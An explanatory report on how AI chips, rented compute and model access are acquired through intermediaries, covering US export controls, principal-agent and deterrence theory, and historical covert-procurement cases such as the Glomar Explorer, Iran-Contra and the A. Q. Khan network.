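# Acquiring AI compute and model access through intermediaries: oversight and legal accountability

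## What it means to acquire compute or model access through someone else

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) need specialised chips, data centres to run them in, and often access to models that others have trained. Many get these through another party, such as a distributor, a cloud company, a contractor or a subsidiary. Most such arrangements are routine, but they become a problem when the people entitled to supervise an acquisition cannot tell whom it serves.

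Suppose a developer in China wants a processor that US law forbids Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell to it. A reseller in Singapore may legally buy the same processor. The reseller installs it in a data centre in Malaysia and rents time on it to the developer over the internet, so the chip never enters China. Nvidia contracts with the reseller, invoices the reseller, and knows about the developer only what the reseller chooses to tell it. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes the same gap, in which a company that cannot legally buy the processor can still rent time on one. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, companies in Singapore could buy advanced AI chips for their data centres without a US licence until November 2026, so Nvidia's sale to the reseller needed no official approval.

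### The parties, and what it means to supervise them

The developer in this chain is the *principal*, the organisation for whose benefit someone acquires something, whether or not its name appears on the contract. The reseller is an *intermediary*, a person or company that acquires, holds, moves or passes on goods or services for a principal. If a separate firm runs the data centre, it is an intermediary too. The *end user* is whoever finally uses the chips, computing power or model. Here the developer is both principal and end user. If a ministry instead paid for a cluster of chips that only university researchers used, the ministry would be the principal and the researchers would be the end users.

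A reseller's *beneficial owner* is the person or company that ultimately owns or controls it, whoever its nominal owners are. The company register might list two local directors and a local shareholder, while the money and instructions come from the developer's founder. The reseller is then a *front company*, which appears to be the buyer but acts for a concealed principal.

All of these parties are people or companies. A *software agent* is an AI system that can place orders or open accounts itself, unlike an "agent" in trade law, which has long meant a human or corporate representative. Nobody can fine or prosecute a program, so when a software agent orders computing power, responsibility for the order traces back to whoever put the program to work and gave it the means to pay.

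*Oversight* means that those entitled to supervise an acquisition can see it, stop it and correct it. *Accountability* means that an identifiable person or body must explain the acquisition and bear the consequences. Either can exist without the other. A board may receive full monthly reports on a contractor's purchases even though no named executive is accountable for them. A court may punish a reseller years after the chips have gone, when it is too late for anyone to stop the acquisition.

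### What changes hands

Three different things can pass along such a chain, and an overseer's options depend heavily on which one it is.

A buyer of **chips** receives physical hardware, usually whole servers with the processors already inside, and can then use, lease, relocate or resell it. The seller keeps a record of the sale and perhaps a warranty relationship, but it cannot take the hardware back. A leasing company may also own servers that a data-centre operator holds and a third firm uses. *Diversion* means sending a controlled item to a user or use other than the one declared or permitted, and with chips it depends largely on where the hardware went.

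With **rented compute**, the customer uses chips that stay in the operator's data centre. *Compute* is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and the customer gets a contractual right to some of it, for a set period or on a set number of chips, along with login credentials. The customer sends in data and programs and gets back results, which for a developer may include a finished model. This is *remote access*, which the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre without receiving the underlying hardware, software or technology. The operator can cut the customer off at any moment, which a seller of chips cannot do. The company that sold the chips to the operator has no contract with the customer. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates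 that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, which cites Nikkei Asia.

**Model access** comes in two forms. In the more common one, the customer has an account, or a key that lets its own software send requests through a programming interface. The model stays on the provider's machines, and the provider can log the traffic and close the account. If a reseller holds the account and serves its own customers through it, the provider may see one large client where there are hundreds of users. The other form is a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. Anyone who has this file can run the model on any suitable hardware, alter it and pass it on, and the original developer can't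 shut it off, so controlling copies of the weights is more like controlling chips than controlling a subscription.

### Why organisations delegate

Buying AI compute through intermediaries is normal. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, part of its annual report filed in February 2026, separates direct customers, such as distributors, server makers and cloud companies, from indirect customers, who buy Nvidia's products through them. The indirect group includes AI developers, ordinary businesses and public bodies. Nvidia reports revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan brought in $42.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2026, and Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data-centre portion was for end customers based in the United States and Europe. The remaining 24% is no sign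 of wrongdoing, but overseers can often learn little from the name on a large order about who will use the goods.

The ordinary reasons are easy to list:

- Expertise. Few organisations can design and assemble a large cluster, and even some of Nvidia's direct customers bring in outside integrators to complete the build.
- Financing. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) cites the International Energy Agency for capital spending of more than $400 billion by five technology companies in 2025. A smaller developer cannot spend on that scale, so it rents, or it has a lessor buy the hardware.
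- Speed. Advanced chips are in short supply, and a cloud company that already has them running can start serving a customer well before a new order would arrive.
- Local presence. Somebody has to hold the lease, the power connection and the permits in the country where the machines stand, and a local firm may be the only practical candidate.
- Commercial confidentiality. A developer may not want rivals to know how much compute it is buying, or landowners to know that a rich company wants their field.

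The improper reason to use an intermediary is to hide the principal from someone with a right to know who it is, whether a regulator, a seller legally required to check its customers, or the organisation's own board.

Overseers cannot easily tell these purposes apart, because the same legal forms serve all of them. A new subsidiary, a resale agreement, a lease or a confidentiality clause looks the same on paper whether the aim is to hide plans from a competitor or to get around a prohibition. The useful test is whom the arrangement hides the principal from. An intermediary can keep the principal's identity from competitors and still disclose it fully to a regulator or a supplier's compliance staff, so commercial secrecy is not a good reason for refusing to tell either of them who the customer is.

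### Export controls in brief

US export controls are the most developed body of law on who may receive which chips. Export controls require a government's permission before certain goods, software or technology leave a country or reach certain users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls on chips under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

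A processor can remain under US export rules after several sales between foreign companies, because jurisdiction follows the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (April 2026 text) covers all US-origin goods wherever they are, and certain foreign-made goods that are the direct product of specified US technology or software. An *export* is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, or the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country. A *reexport* is a shipment from one foreign country to another. A *transfer (in-country)* is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, as when a firm in Kuala Lumpur gives its servers to another firm in the city. Goods that pass through Singapore on their way from the United States to China are legally an export to China.

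Many items covered by the EAR need no *licence*, which is BIS's approval for a transaction. Whether one is needed depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. The *Entity List*, which newspapers usually call a trade blacklist, names foreign parties to whom nobody may supply controlled items without a licence.

The EAR's terms for the parties are narrower than those defined above. *General instructions for license applications* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) defines an "intermediate consignee" as an agent, such as a bank or forwarding company, that takes possession of goods in order to deliver them, and the "end-user" as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses them. A reseller that buys chips in its own name and rents them out is not an intermediate consignee under that definition, and its tenant is hard to describe as the end-user because the tenant uses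 the chips but never receives them. Read literally, the definitions could leave the tenant, the party that matters most, off a correctly completed form.

Renting compute is also hard to classify as an export, reexport or transfer. According to WilmerHale, BIS advised for years that supplying computing capacity fell outside the EAR because the supplier doesn't ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user.

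### US chip controls from 2022 to the autumn of 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first broad export controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced computing chips and computers containing them, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), and required a licence to send these items to China. Chip designers could still build products just under the performance limits, as Nvidia did.

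In October 2023, BIS tightened the limits it had set a year earlier. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the revised rule dropped a chip's interconnect bandwidth as a criterion and added a limit on performance density, so that buyers could not combine many smaller chips into something equally powerful. According to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), BIS had also seen Chinese entities use third countries to divert or reach restricted items. In response, it extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It also required a licence anywhere in the world if the chips were for a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another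 country under a US arms embargo. Sellers therefore had to know who owned the buyer as well as where the chips were going.

Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were not on the longer list of countries. According to a commentary in the National Law Review (2026), they soon ranked among the top importers of advanced AI chips, largely because data centres there served Chinese customers. The commentary also suggests that some of the chips may have gone on to China. The 2023 rule did not expressly say whether chips were "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on them, but BIS now maintains that they were.

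In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set a worldwide licence requirement with an allowance for smaller purchases of up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per customer per year. TPP is the EAR's measure of a chip's power. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre processor, has a TPP of 15,832, so the allowance came to roughly 1,700 such chips. The rule also covered model weights. In May, days before it was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations. The April 2026 version still contains a provision that brings certain model weights under US jurisdiction if they were produced abroad on controlled equipment. BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule only in November 2026. Reuters connects the period between the May announcement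 and the rescission with the growth of data centres in places such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent chips they were unable to buy.

Direct sales to China became harder. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to comply with the earlier export limits. Early in 2025 the US government told the company that the H20 would need a licence too, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, as The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports.

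In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a stronger chip than the H20 but not Nvidia's best, to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. According to ABC News, a BIS rule of January 2026 put the change into practice by having officials review applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming refusal as the 2023 rule had required. In November 2026 a House committee released data showing approvals for nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The data do not establish how many of those chips arrived.

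Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors remained off limits to buyers in China. Data centres in Singapore or Malaysia could still order them without a licence and rent them out, until BIS's rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026.

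## How delegation weakens oversight

Anyone who supervises an acquisition made through an intermediary depends on people who know more about it. Economists study this dependence in principal-agent theory. In 1973, Stephen Ross, one of its early theorists, described an agency relationship as one in which an agent acts for a principal in some range of decisions. In the chip trade, the intermediary corresponds to the agent.

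The theory mostly concerns agents who cheat their own principals. In a covert purchase, the intermediary may serve its principal well, since a reseller that hides a developer from Nvidia is doing what the developer pays it to do. But the reseller is an unreliable agent for others who depend on it to identify the customer, such as the manufacturer and the export authority. They struggle to judge how well it does this.

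### Hidden information and hidden action

*The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) distinguishes two problems: *hidden information*, where the agent knows something relevant that the other side doesn't, and *hidden action*, where the agent does something the other side can't observe. A reseller has hidden information if it orders servers knowing that an undeclared tenant will use them. The problem is hidden action if the reseller orders them in good faith and quietly leases them to someone else a year later.

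Questions before the sale can uncover a tenant who already exists, but only visits, usage data or records from after delivery will reveal one who arrives later. Hidden information also affects who tries to buy. Magazinnik's lecture slides, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, give the example of smokers who sign up for health insurance. By the same logic, a seller known for asking few questions will attract the buyers with the most to hide.

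### Competence against control

*The Governor's Dilemma* (Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl, 2020) describes a trade-off in governing through intermediaries. A governor picks an intermediary for abilities the governor lacks, such as expertise or local access, but those abilities make the intermediary hard to judge and replace, and therefore hard to control. Tight control stops the intermediary from using those abilities. Suppose a developer hires a Malaysian firm because it knows the local landlords and the power company. The developer would lose much of the speed it was paying for if head office had to approve every lease, but if head office approved none, the board would hear about the leases after the firm had signed them.

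A model by Gailmard and Patty, which Magazinnik summarises, reaches a similar result for civil servants. Some officials ("slackers") care mainly about their pay, while others ("zealots") care about policy. Only zealots acquire expertise, and only if they are given the discretion to use it, so a government gets either unskilled officials or skilled ones with their own agenda. The result applies only partly to a company buying chips, because the model assumes that government cannot match private salaries. The company can pay for expertise, but paying an expert more doesn't enable it to check the expert's work.

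### Inspections and complaints

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In *police-patrol* oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, holding hearings and making field observations. In *fire-alarm* oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge agency decisions in court, then waits for them to complain. The paper argues that legislators prefer fire alarms because other people do most of the monitoring. It concludes that agencies could be highly accountable to Congress even if Congress seldom inspected them.

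Their conclusion depends on someone noticing the harm and wanting to report it. When chips are diverted, there may be no such person. The seller is paid, the intermediary earns its margin and the end user gets the chips, while any harm falls on a public that doesn't see the transaction. A dismissed employee or a losing bidder might come forward, but an overseer can hardly rely on that.

An overseer who receives a report must still decide whether to believe it. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) models this decision mathematically. A legislator must accept or reject a proposal without knowing whether it would improve on existing policy. A better-informed party calls the proposal "better" or "worse", and may lie. With probability *v*, an outside verifier reveals the truth and a liar incurs a penalty *t*, so the expected penalty for lying is *t* × *v*. The legislator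 can also spend resources to investigate directly.

Four things help the legislator learn from the message, and each has a counterpart when a reseller signs a statement that a university will use its servers:

- An expected penalty for lying, for example a fine for a false statement.
- Costly action that the overseer can observe. A university that has already paid to build a server hall is more likely to be a real customer.
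- Similar interests. A reseller paid per server has little reason to share the regulator's concerns.
- The possibility of verification, as when the data-centre operator reports separately on who logs in.

Except in extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient, but if all four are missing, the legislator learns nothing from the message. If direct investigation is also too expensive, delegation amounts to abdication, because the legislator can still punish and reward but does not know when to do either. A regulator with strong powers but no information about who is using the servers is in the same position.

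As Lupia and McCubbins note, a penalty for lying need not be large or certain to be useful, but a small expected penalty deters only lies that bring a small benefit. A signed end-user statement is therefore least reliable for the orders where diversion would be most profitable.

### Reasons not to know

Unlike the overseers discussed so far, a seller may not want to know the truth. If a distributor learns that the real end user of an order is a company it cannot lawfully supply, it has to refuse the order, but if it never asks, it can book the revenue. *Deliberate ignorance* means avoiding a question because the answer might create a duty to act.

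*Deniability* is an arrangement, within an organisation or along a chain of intermediaries, in which subordinates or contractors keep the details to themselves so that their superiors can later say, perhaps truthfully, that nobody told them. The supply network in the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s is a well-known example. US export law limits the protection this gives a company, because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define knowledge to include awareness inferred from conscious disregard of facts.

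Deliberate ignorance is hard to tell from carelessness because the seller's file contains no questions in either case. It helps to look at what the seller did check. A distributor that thoroughly checked whether a new customer could pay, but never checked who owned it, had the means to investigate and chose where to use them.

### A worked example of information loss

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a distributor, a server maker, a reseller and a data-centre operator stand between a chip manufacturer and the end user. Each passes on the end user's true identity with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The manufacturer then learns it with probability

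0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

so ordinary carelessness loses the end user about a third of the time. If one of the four conceals the end user deliberately, its 0.9 becomes 0 and so does the whole product, however honest the other three are. The manufacturer may not even notice a gap, because a competent concealer supplies a plausible false name, which the honest companies then pass on faithfully.

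More diligence by the honest companies therefore can't reveal the real user when another company is dishonest, but a check that bypasses the chain can. If an inspector who visits the data centre identifies the real user half the time, independently of the paperwork, the chance of learning the truth rises from 0.66 to about 0.83 when all four companies are honest, and from 0 to 0.5 when one of them is not.

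### When diversion pays

An intermediary that cares only about money gains from diversion when

gain > probability of detection × penalty

If an intermediary stands to make $5 million and has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $5 million ÷ 0.05 = $100 million to deter it. This assumes that every intermediary caught is punished. Lupia and McCubbins treat the chance of catching a liar and the chance of punishing one already caught as separate factors. If the authorities punish only half of the intermediaries they catch, the penalty must exceed $200 million.

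Few resellers own close to that much. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens when a party cannot pay for the harm it causes. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have. The penalty in the formula should therefore be the smaller of the legal penalty and the intermediary's assets.

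A front company with $2 million that could gain $5 million from diversion, with a 5% chance of detection, faces an expected loss of $100,000 (5% of $2 million). Raising the legal penalty from $100 million to $1 billion doesn't change that loss, because the company can't pay more than it has. If the owners have already taken the profit out, even certain detection would cost the company only $2 million, so diversion would still pay. If the authorities could also seize the profit, certain detection would deter diversion, but with a 5% chance of detection the expected loss would still be only $350,000. Owners can easily keep a company's assets this low. Shavell noted that US states typically required no minimum capital to set up a company.

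In Shavell's model, the poorest parties take no care under strict liability, which makes a party pay for any harm it causes. A negligence rule gives a party a stronger reason to take care, even if its assets are somewhat less than the harm it might cause, because it pays nothing if it took proper care. A rule that protects sellers who carry out specified checks could therefore lead a medium-sized reseller to take more care. But Shavell's model concerns accidents, and such a rule would do little about a front company, which makes its money from the diversion itself.

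There are several possible remedies, none of them complete:

- Minimum assets. These would keep out empty companies, along with some small honest ones. Shavell's example is a chemical plant whose expected accident losses are $100,000: a rule demanding $2 million in assets would exclude operators who could easily cover that expected loss.
- Compulsory liability insurance. It improves care if the insurer can observe what the insured does, and can make things worse if not. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found the same split. Contracts that cover unlawful conduct may also be void, so insurance is a poor fit for deliberate diversion.
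- Liability for someone richer, such as a parent company. This works to the extent that the richer party has assets at stake and can control the intermediary. It looks the most promising of the financial remedies for chips, whose supply chains usually include at least one large company able to refuse a shipment.
- Criminal liability. Prison can deter a director whose company has nothing to lose, provided that the authorities can reach the director.

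Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish the injurer who cannot pay from the "disappearing defendant" whom nobody catches. Earlier writers had used the terms interchangeably. A front company can be both, and fixing one problem leaves the other. Hiring more inspectors does not give the company money to pay damages, and requiring it to hold capital does not help authorities find owners who have closed it and left.

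### When an intermediary improves oversight

The same arithmetic can favour delegation. Suppose a licensed distributor earns $15 million a year from its chip business and would lose that business permanently if caught diverting chips. At a discount rate of 10%, the future profits are worth $150 million today. A 5% chance of losing them is an expected loss of $7.5 million, which exceeds the $5 million gain from diversion even without a fine. If regular audits raise the chance of detection to 25%, the expected loss exceeds the gain for any business worth more than $20 million.

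A licensed, audited distributor may know things that the manufacturer could not easily find out. It visits customers, repairs their machines and sees when a small firm orders more servers than its building could power. The authorities can withdraw its licence and use audits to verify what it reports. An overseer may well learn more from one such distributor than from direct sales to hundreds of unfamiliar buyers.

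This argument has limits. A single order that brings in $10 million from diversion would outweigh the $7.5 million expected loss, so very large orders need separate checks. The threat of losing a licence also deters less if the holder expects to lose it anyway, perhaps because the rules are about to change. An auditor whom the intermediary chooses and pays also has an incentive not to investigate thoroughly.

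### Conditions for lost oversight

Six conditions follow from these mechanisms, and an overseer can test for each in a particular arrangement.

1. The principal is concealed. Ask the intermediary who is paying and who gives the instructions, then check the answer with a source it does not control.
2. Nobody outside the chain has a right to inspect. The contracts and the local law should show whether anyone can visit the machines or see usage logs after delivery.
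3. Authority is split. Ask each supervising body who could stop the transaction. If they name each other, probably no one will. Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2013) surveyed US federal executives and found that Congress had less influence over agencies, relative to the White House, when more committees were involved. This is evidence about legislatures, and only suggestive for companies and export authorities.
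4. The seller has an interest in not asking. Find out whether the person who approves customers can refuse a large order, and whether that person's pay depends on sales.
5. The intermediary is out of legal reach. Does it have staff or assets anywhere that a court or regulator could act against them?
6. There are no records. Pick one server, or one month of rented time, and try to trace it from the original order to the end user.

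Split authority and an intermediary beyond legal reach can stop an overseer from acting even when it knows what is happening. The other four conditions prevent it from finding out. Any one of them may be tolerable alone, but the worst combination is a concealed principal, no right to inspect and no records, because the overseer then has nothing to check a false name against.

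## What past covert procurement through private agents shows

Governments bought things secretly through private companies long before anyone restricted AI chips. Some of those purchases are documented in court judgments, declassified minutes or official inquiries, which makes them easier to study than a chip deal still under investigation. This section compares four of them by who authorised the purchase, who knew about it, who paid, who could stop it, and who was held accountable afterwards.

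### Howard Hughes and the Glomar Explorer

In March 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific, north-west of Hawaii. The United States found the wreck, and the CIA set out to lift it from a depth of about 16,500 feet. The lift required a huge purpose-built ship, and it could succeed only if the Soviet Union did not learn what the ship was for. The *Hughes Glomar Explorer* therefore went to sea under the cover story that it was a deep-ocean mining vessel belonging to the industrialist Howard Hughes.

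According to the CIA's declassified history, as summarised in *Project Azorian* (Aid, Burr and Blanton, 2010), President Nixon approved the project's task force in August 1969, ordered the work to continue in December 1972 and approved the mission itself in June 1974. He gave the last approval on condition that the ship not start work until he had left a summit in Moscow. A committee of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's main forum for foreign and defence policy, supervised the programme, according to an affidavit quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Military Audit Project v. Casey* (1981).

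Hughes suited the CIA because hardly anyone supervised him. Robarge (2012), in *The Glomar Explorer in Film and Print*, quotes two historians who called his companies the perfect front because they were privately owned and did not answer to stockholders or the securities regulator. According to a 1974 memo to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, Hughes was the sole stockholder and "habitually operates in secrecy". The same features would make a company a good front for buying chips.

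A formal contract governed the cover arrangement. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. County of Los Angeles* (1979) describes a classified agreement of December 1972 between the United States, the engineering firm Global Marine and Hughes's Summa Corporation. Summa was to act as an "undisclosed agent", presenting itself as the ship's operator and registering the ship in its own name, but the contract expressly stated that the ship belonged to the United States.

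Few people knew this, and some officials with a legitimate interest did not. Summa told the Coast Guard that it owned the ship. Los Angeles County believed the registration and billed Summa about $4.4 million in property tax for 1974 and $3.1 million for 1975. In August 1975 the county's tax collector tried to seize the ship at its mooring. The federal government, which had decided ten days earlier to acknowledge that it owned the ship, went to court and won. Tax immunity depended on "practical ownership" rather than the name on the register, and the 1972 contract made clear that the government was the practical owner.

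The money for the *Glomar Explorer* came from the US Treasury through intermediaries. *The Glomar Explorer Program and Public Release* (Bennett, 2024) quotes an affidavit in which the CIA's finance director said the agency used them "to break the payor-payee chain". Press reports put the cost at $350 million, and Aid and his co-editors mention later estimates of up to $500 million. It is less clear whether Congress knew it was paying for the ship. George Bush, then the CIA's director, told the court that congressional committees heard the agency's budget in closed session, but he would neither admit nor deny that the CIA held any records of spending on the ship, so his statement doesn't establish that legislators knew.

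Officials in the executive branch could stop the project and came close to doing so. Cost overruns nearly ended it in August 1971. In 1972 the deputy secretary of defence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and three other senior defence officials recommended ending it, arguing that the CIA had overestimated how much intelligence it was likely to produce. Nixon overruled them. Bad news also reached the president quickly. At his first NSC meeting as president, in August 1974, Gerald Ford asked about the ship and heard that part of the submarine had broken off during the lift, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*.

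The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* describes the supervisors' January 1975 argument over a second attempt. Joseph Sisco of the State Department thought the expense was indefensible and the risk of a Soviet reaction too high. William Clements, the deputy secretary of defence, conceded that the gain could not have justified $250 million, but said most of that was already spent and finishing would take only another $25 million or $30 million. His reasoning was sound, and it is also a good argument for holding the hard review early, because by the time the committee met, almost any benefit would have outweighed the remaining cost.

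The same minutes record that William Colby, then the CIA's director, said he would have to tell the vice president's commission on the agency about the Hughes connection. Kissinger replied that Colby could not go before the commission, so the people supervising the project were ready to keep other supervisors out.

Exposure ended the operation, which internal objections had failed to stop. According to the CIA, thieves broke into Summa's offices in June 1974, and the search for a missing document alerted the press. Ford approved the second mission on 6 February 1975, and the Los Angeles Times published its first story the next day. By June, a Soviet tug had been watching the site for more than two months. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger passed on the supervising committee's unanimous advice to stop, and Ford accepted it.

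There was little public accountability. The CIA answered requests for its files by refusing to confirm or deny that they existed, a reply still known as the "Glomar response". It later acknowledged about 128,000 programme records. Bennett recounts that it released 16 of these in full and 134 in part to a reporter who sued for them. In 1981 the D.C. Circuit let the government withhold the rest of what she and other requesters had asked for.

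### Secord, Hakim and the Iran-Contra affair

Richard Secord and Albert Hakim also made purchases through private companies for a purpose that officials wanted to keep secret, but this time Congress had forbidden the purpose. From October 1984 to October 1986, the strictest version of the Boland Amendment prohibited aid to the military activities of the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government.

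Secord was a retired air force general and Hakim was his business partner. According to the Office of Independent Counsel's *The Enterprise and Its Finances*, their company, Stanford Technology Trading Group International, dated from 1983 and the two men controlled it completely. They also formed several shell companies in Switzerland. In autumn 1984 Oliver North, a Marine officer on the NSC staff, introduced Secord to a contra leader who needed help buying arms. Investigators later called the resulting network "the Enterprise".

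Congress appropriated none of the money that kept the contra supply operation going. A contribution from Saudi Arabia paid for the first arms purchases. Private donors gave through a tax-exempt foundation. The Office of Independent Counsel found that North and two fundraisers illegally used the foundation to fund weapons. A second secret operation sold US arms to Iran, and officials diverted part of the proceeds to the contras. A legislature normally stops a policy by refusing to fund it, but this has little effect when the intermediary can raise money elsewhere.

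It is harder to establish who authorised all this than who authorised the Glomar Explorer. Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel who investigated the affair for seven years, concluded in the Office of Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary* that high-ranking officials had violated laws and executive orders. Lardner and Pincus, reporting on the final report for the Washington Post, wrote that Walsh found "no credible evidence" that President Reagan had broken a criminal law, but found that he had "set the stage" for others' illegal acts by encouraging them to free American hostages in Lebanon and to arm the contras. Reagan and his vice president, George Bush, called the report's conclusions unfair, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe Ties Reagan, Bush to Iran-Contra Cover-Up* (1994). Nixon's orders on the submarine were decisions that a committee could contest and a historian can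 date, but a reviewer has much less to examine when a president encourages a goal and leaves the means to his staff.

The report of the House and Senate Iran-Contra committees describes control of Contra support moving first to the NSC staff in the White House and then outside government. Successive chapters are titled "The NSC Staff Takes Contra Policy Underground" and "The Enterprise Assumes Control of Contra Support". The operations stayed secret until October and November 1986. Even then, Walsh found, officials deliberately deceived Congress about how much the administration had known about the operations and supported them.

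Investigators had to trace the Enterprise's money through its Swiss financial records and bank documents from other countries. They gave immunity to Willard Zucker, its Swiss financial manager, so that he would explain its structure. North, Secord, Hakim and John Poindexter, Reagan's former national security adviser, refused to testify, according to the Office of Independent Counsel. Former CIA director William Casey died before Walsh's staff could question him.

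Congress gave North, Poindexter and Hakim immunity in May and June 1987 to get answers quickly, but this made them harder to punish. According to the National Archives, Walsh doubled his staff to collect evidence before the immunity could taint it. In March 1988 a grand jury indicted the three men and Secord on 23 counts. Hakim later pleaded guilty to two counts and Secord to one. Juries convicted North and Poindexter, but appeal courts overturned both convictions because the immunised testimony might have influenced trial witnesses. President Bush pardoned several other defendants in 1992.

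### The A. Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a scientist in Pakistan's nuclear programme, led a network that sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network agreed to supply Libya with a complete plant of 10,000 centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. This meant buying or making roughly a million parts, according to *AQ Khan Redux?* by RUSI, a British defence think tank.

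No single supplier had to know what it was helping to build. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, arranged for a Malaysian engineering firm, Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), to make $3.4 million worth of components. The buyer on paper was Gulf Technical Industries, a Dubai company. SCOPE's parent company said Gulf Technical had never identified the parts' intended use, The Washington Times (2004) reported. Others in the network procured hundreds of tonnes of aluminium for machining in Malaysia and Switzerland, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010). A South African branch built a system to operate an array of 1,000 centrifuges, the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reported.

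SCOPE admitted making the parts but said that it did not know, and had not been told, where they would end up. It could make this defence without claiming that it had asked. The firm also made parts for cars and the petroleum industry, so its ignorance as a whole is plausible, but it is harder to believe that nobody in the factory knew. Sanger and Bonner reported in the New York Times that a network operative, whom the workers knew only as Tinner, supervised production there.

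Malaysia's authorities also had little information. SCOPE's parent company said it had no duty to tell the government about such exports beyond routine customs procedures. The Malaysian police later concluded that the components could not form a complete centrifuge by themselves, according to the copy of their report published by Iran Watch. An official who examined one crate would have found precision-engineered parts bound for a buyer in Dubai.

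Foreign intelligence services saw more of the network, which they had at least partly penetrated by 2000, according to a history in the archive of Laka, a Dutch nuclear documentation centre. Sanger and Bonner reported that the CIA had also penetrated the factory. In August 2003 satellites tracked a shipment from Malaysia to Dubai, where someone relabelled it "used machinery" and moved it to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. On 4 October authorities examined the ship at Taranto in Italy and confiscated five containers bound for Libya. This was the fourth shipment from the Malaysian factory, which illustrates that an agency that waits to map a network lets some goods leave in the meantime.

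CIA and MI6 officers took the matter to the Malaysian police on 10 November 2003, more than a month after the seizure, according to the *Malaysia Police Report into AQ Khan network* (2004). The police investigated and cooperated with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Whether Pakistan's government authorised the sales remains disputed. Khan confessed on television in February 2004 and said he had acted without the government's authority, but he later withdrew the confession. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Tahir told the police that Khan had spoken of sending uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, by air from Pakistan to Libya in about 2001. If true, officials may have helped the cargo leave the country. But the evidence is thin, because it is the police's account of what Tahir said Khan had said. In South Africa, the police found a videotape of the inner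 workings of Khan's government laboratory. The tape shows that state secrets had got out, but it doesn't show that Khan's superiors had agreed to release them. Whether a state is legally responsible for the actions of someone like Khan is a separate question.

The penalties were light for a trade of this kind. Pakistan's president pardoned Khan a day after his confession. Khan spent years under house arrest but never stood trial. Malaysia's foreign minister declined to say what would happen to Tahir, according to Dawn's *Malaysia silent on fate of middleman* (2004). The people who organised the purchases lived under several legal systems, and no single prosecutor had jurisdiction over them all.

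### Riva Networks and the FBI

The last case is recent and much smaller, and its official record is mostly the FBI's own account. In November 2021 the US government put NSO, an Israeli maker of phone-hacking tools, on the Entity List. Days later a US contractor completed a deal with NSO for Landmark, a tool that locates mobile phones, in this case in Mexico. "Bill Malone", chief executive of "Cleopatra Holdings", signed the contract. Gizmodo, citing the New York Times, reported that Cleopatra was Riva Networks, a New Jersey firm, and that Malone was a pseudonym of its chief executive.

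When the Times revealed the contract in April 2023, White House officials said they had not known about it and told the FBI to find out which agency had used the tool. That July, Mazzetti, Bergman and Goldman (2023) reported in *Who Paid for a Mysterious Spy Tool?* that the FBI had discovered it was the user.

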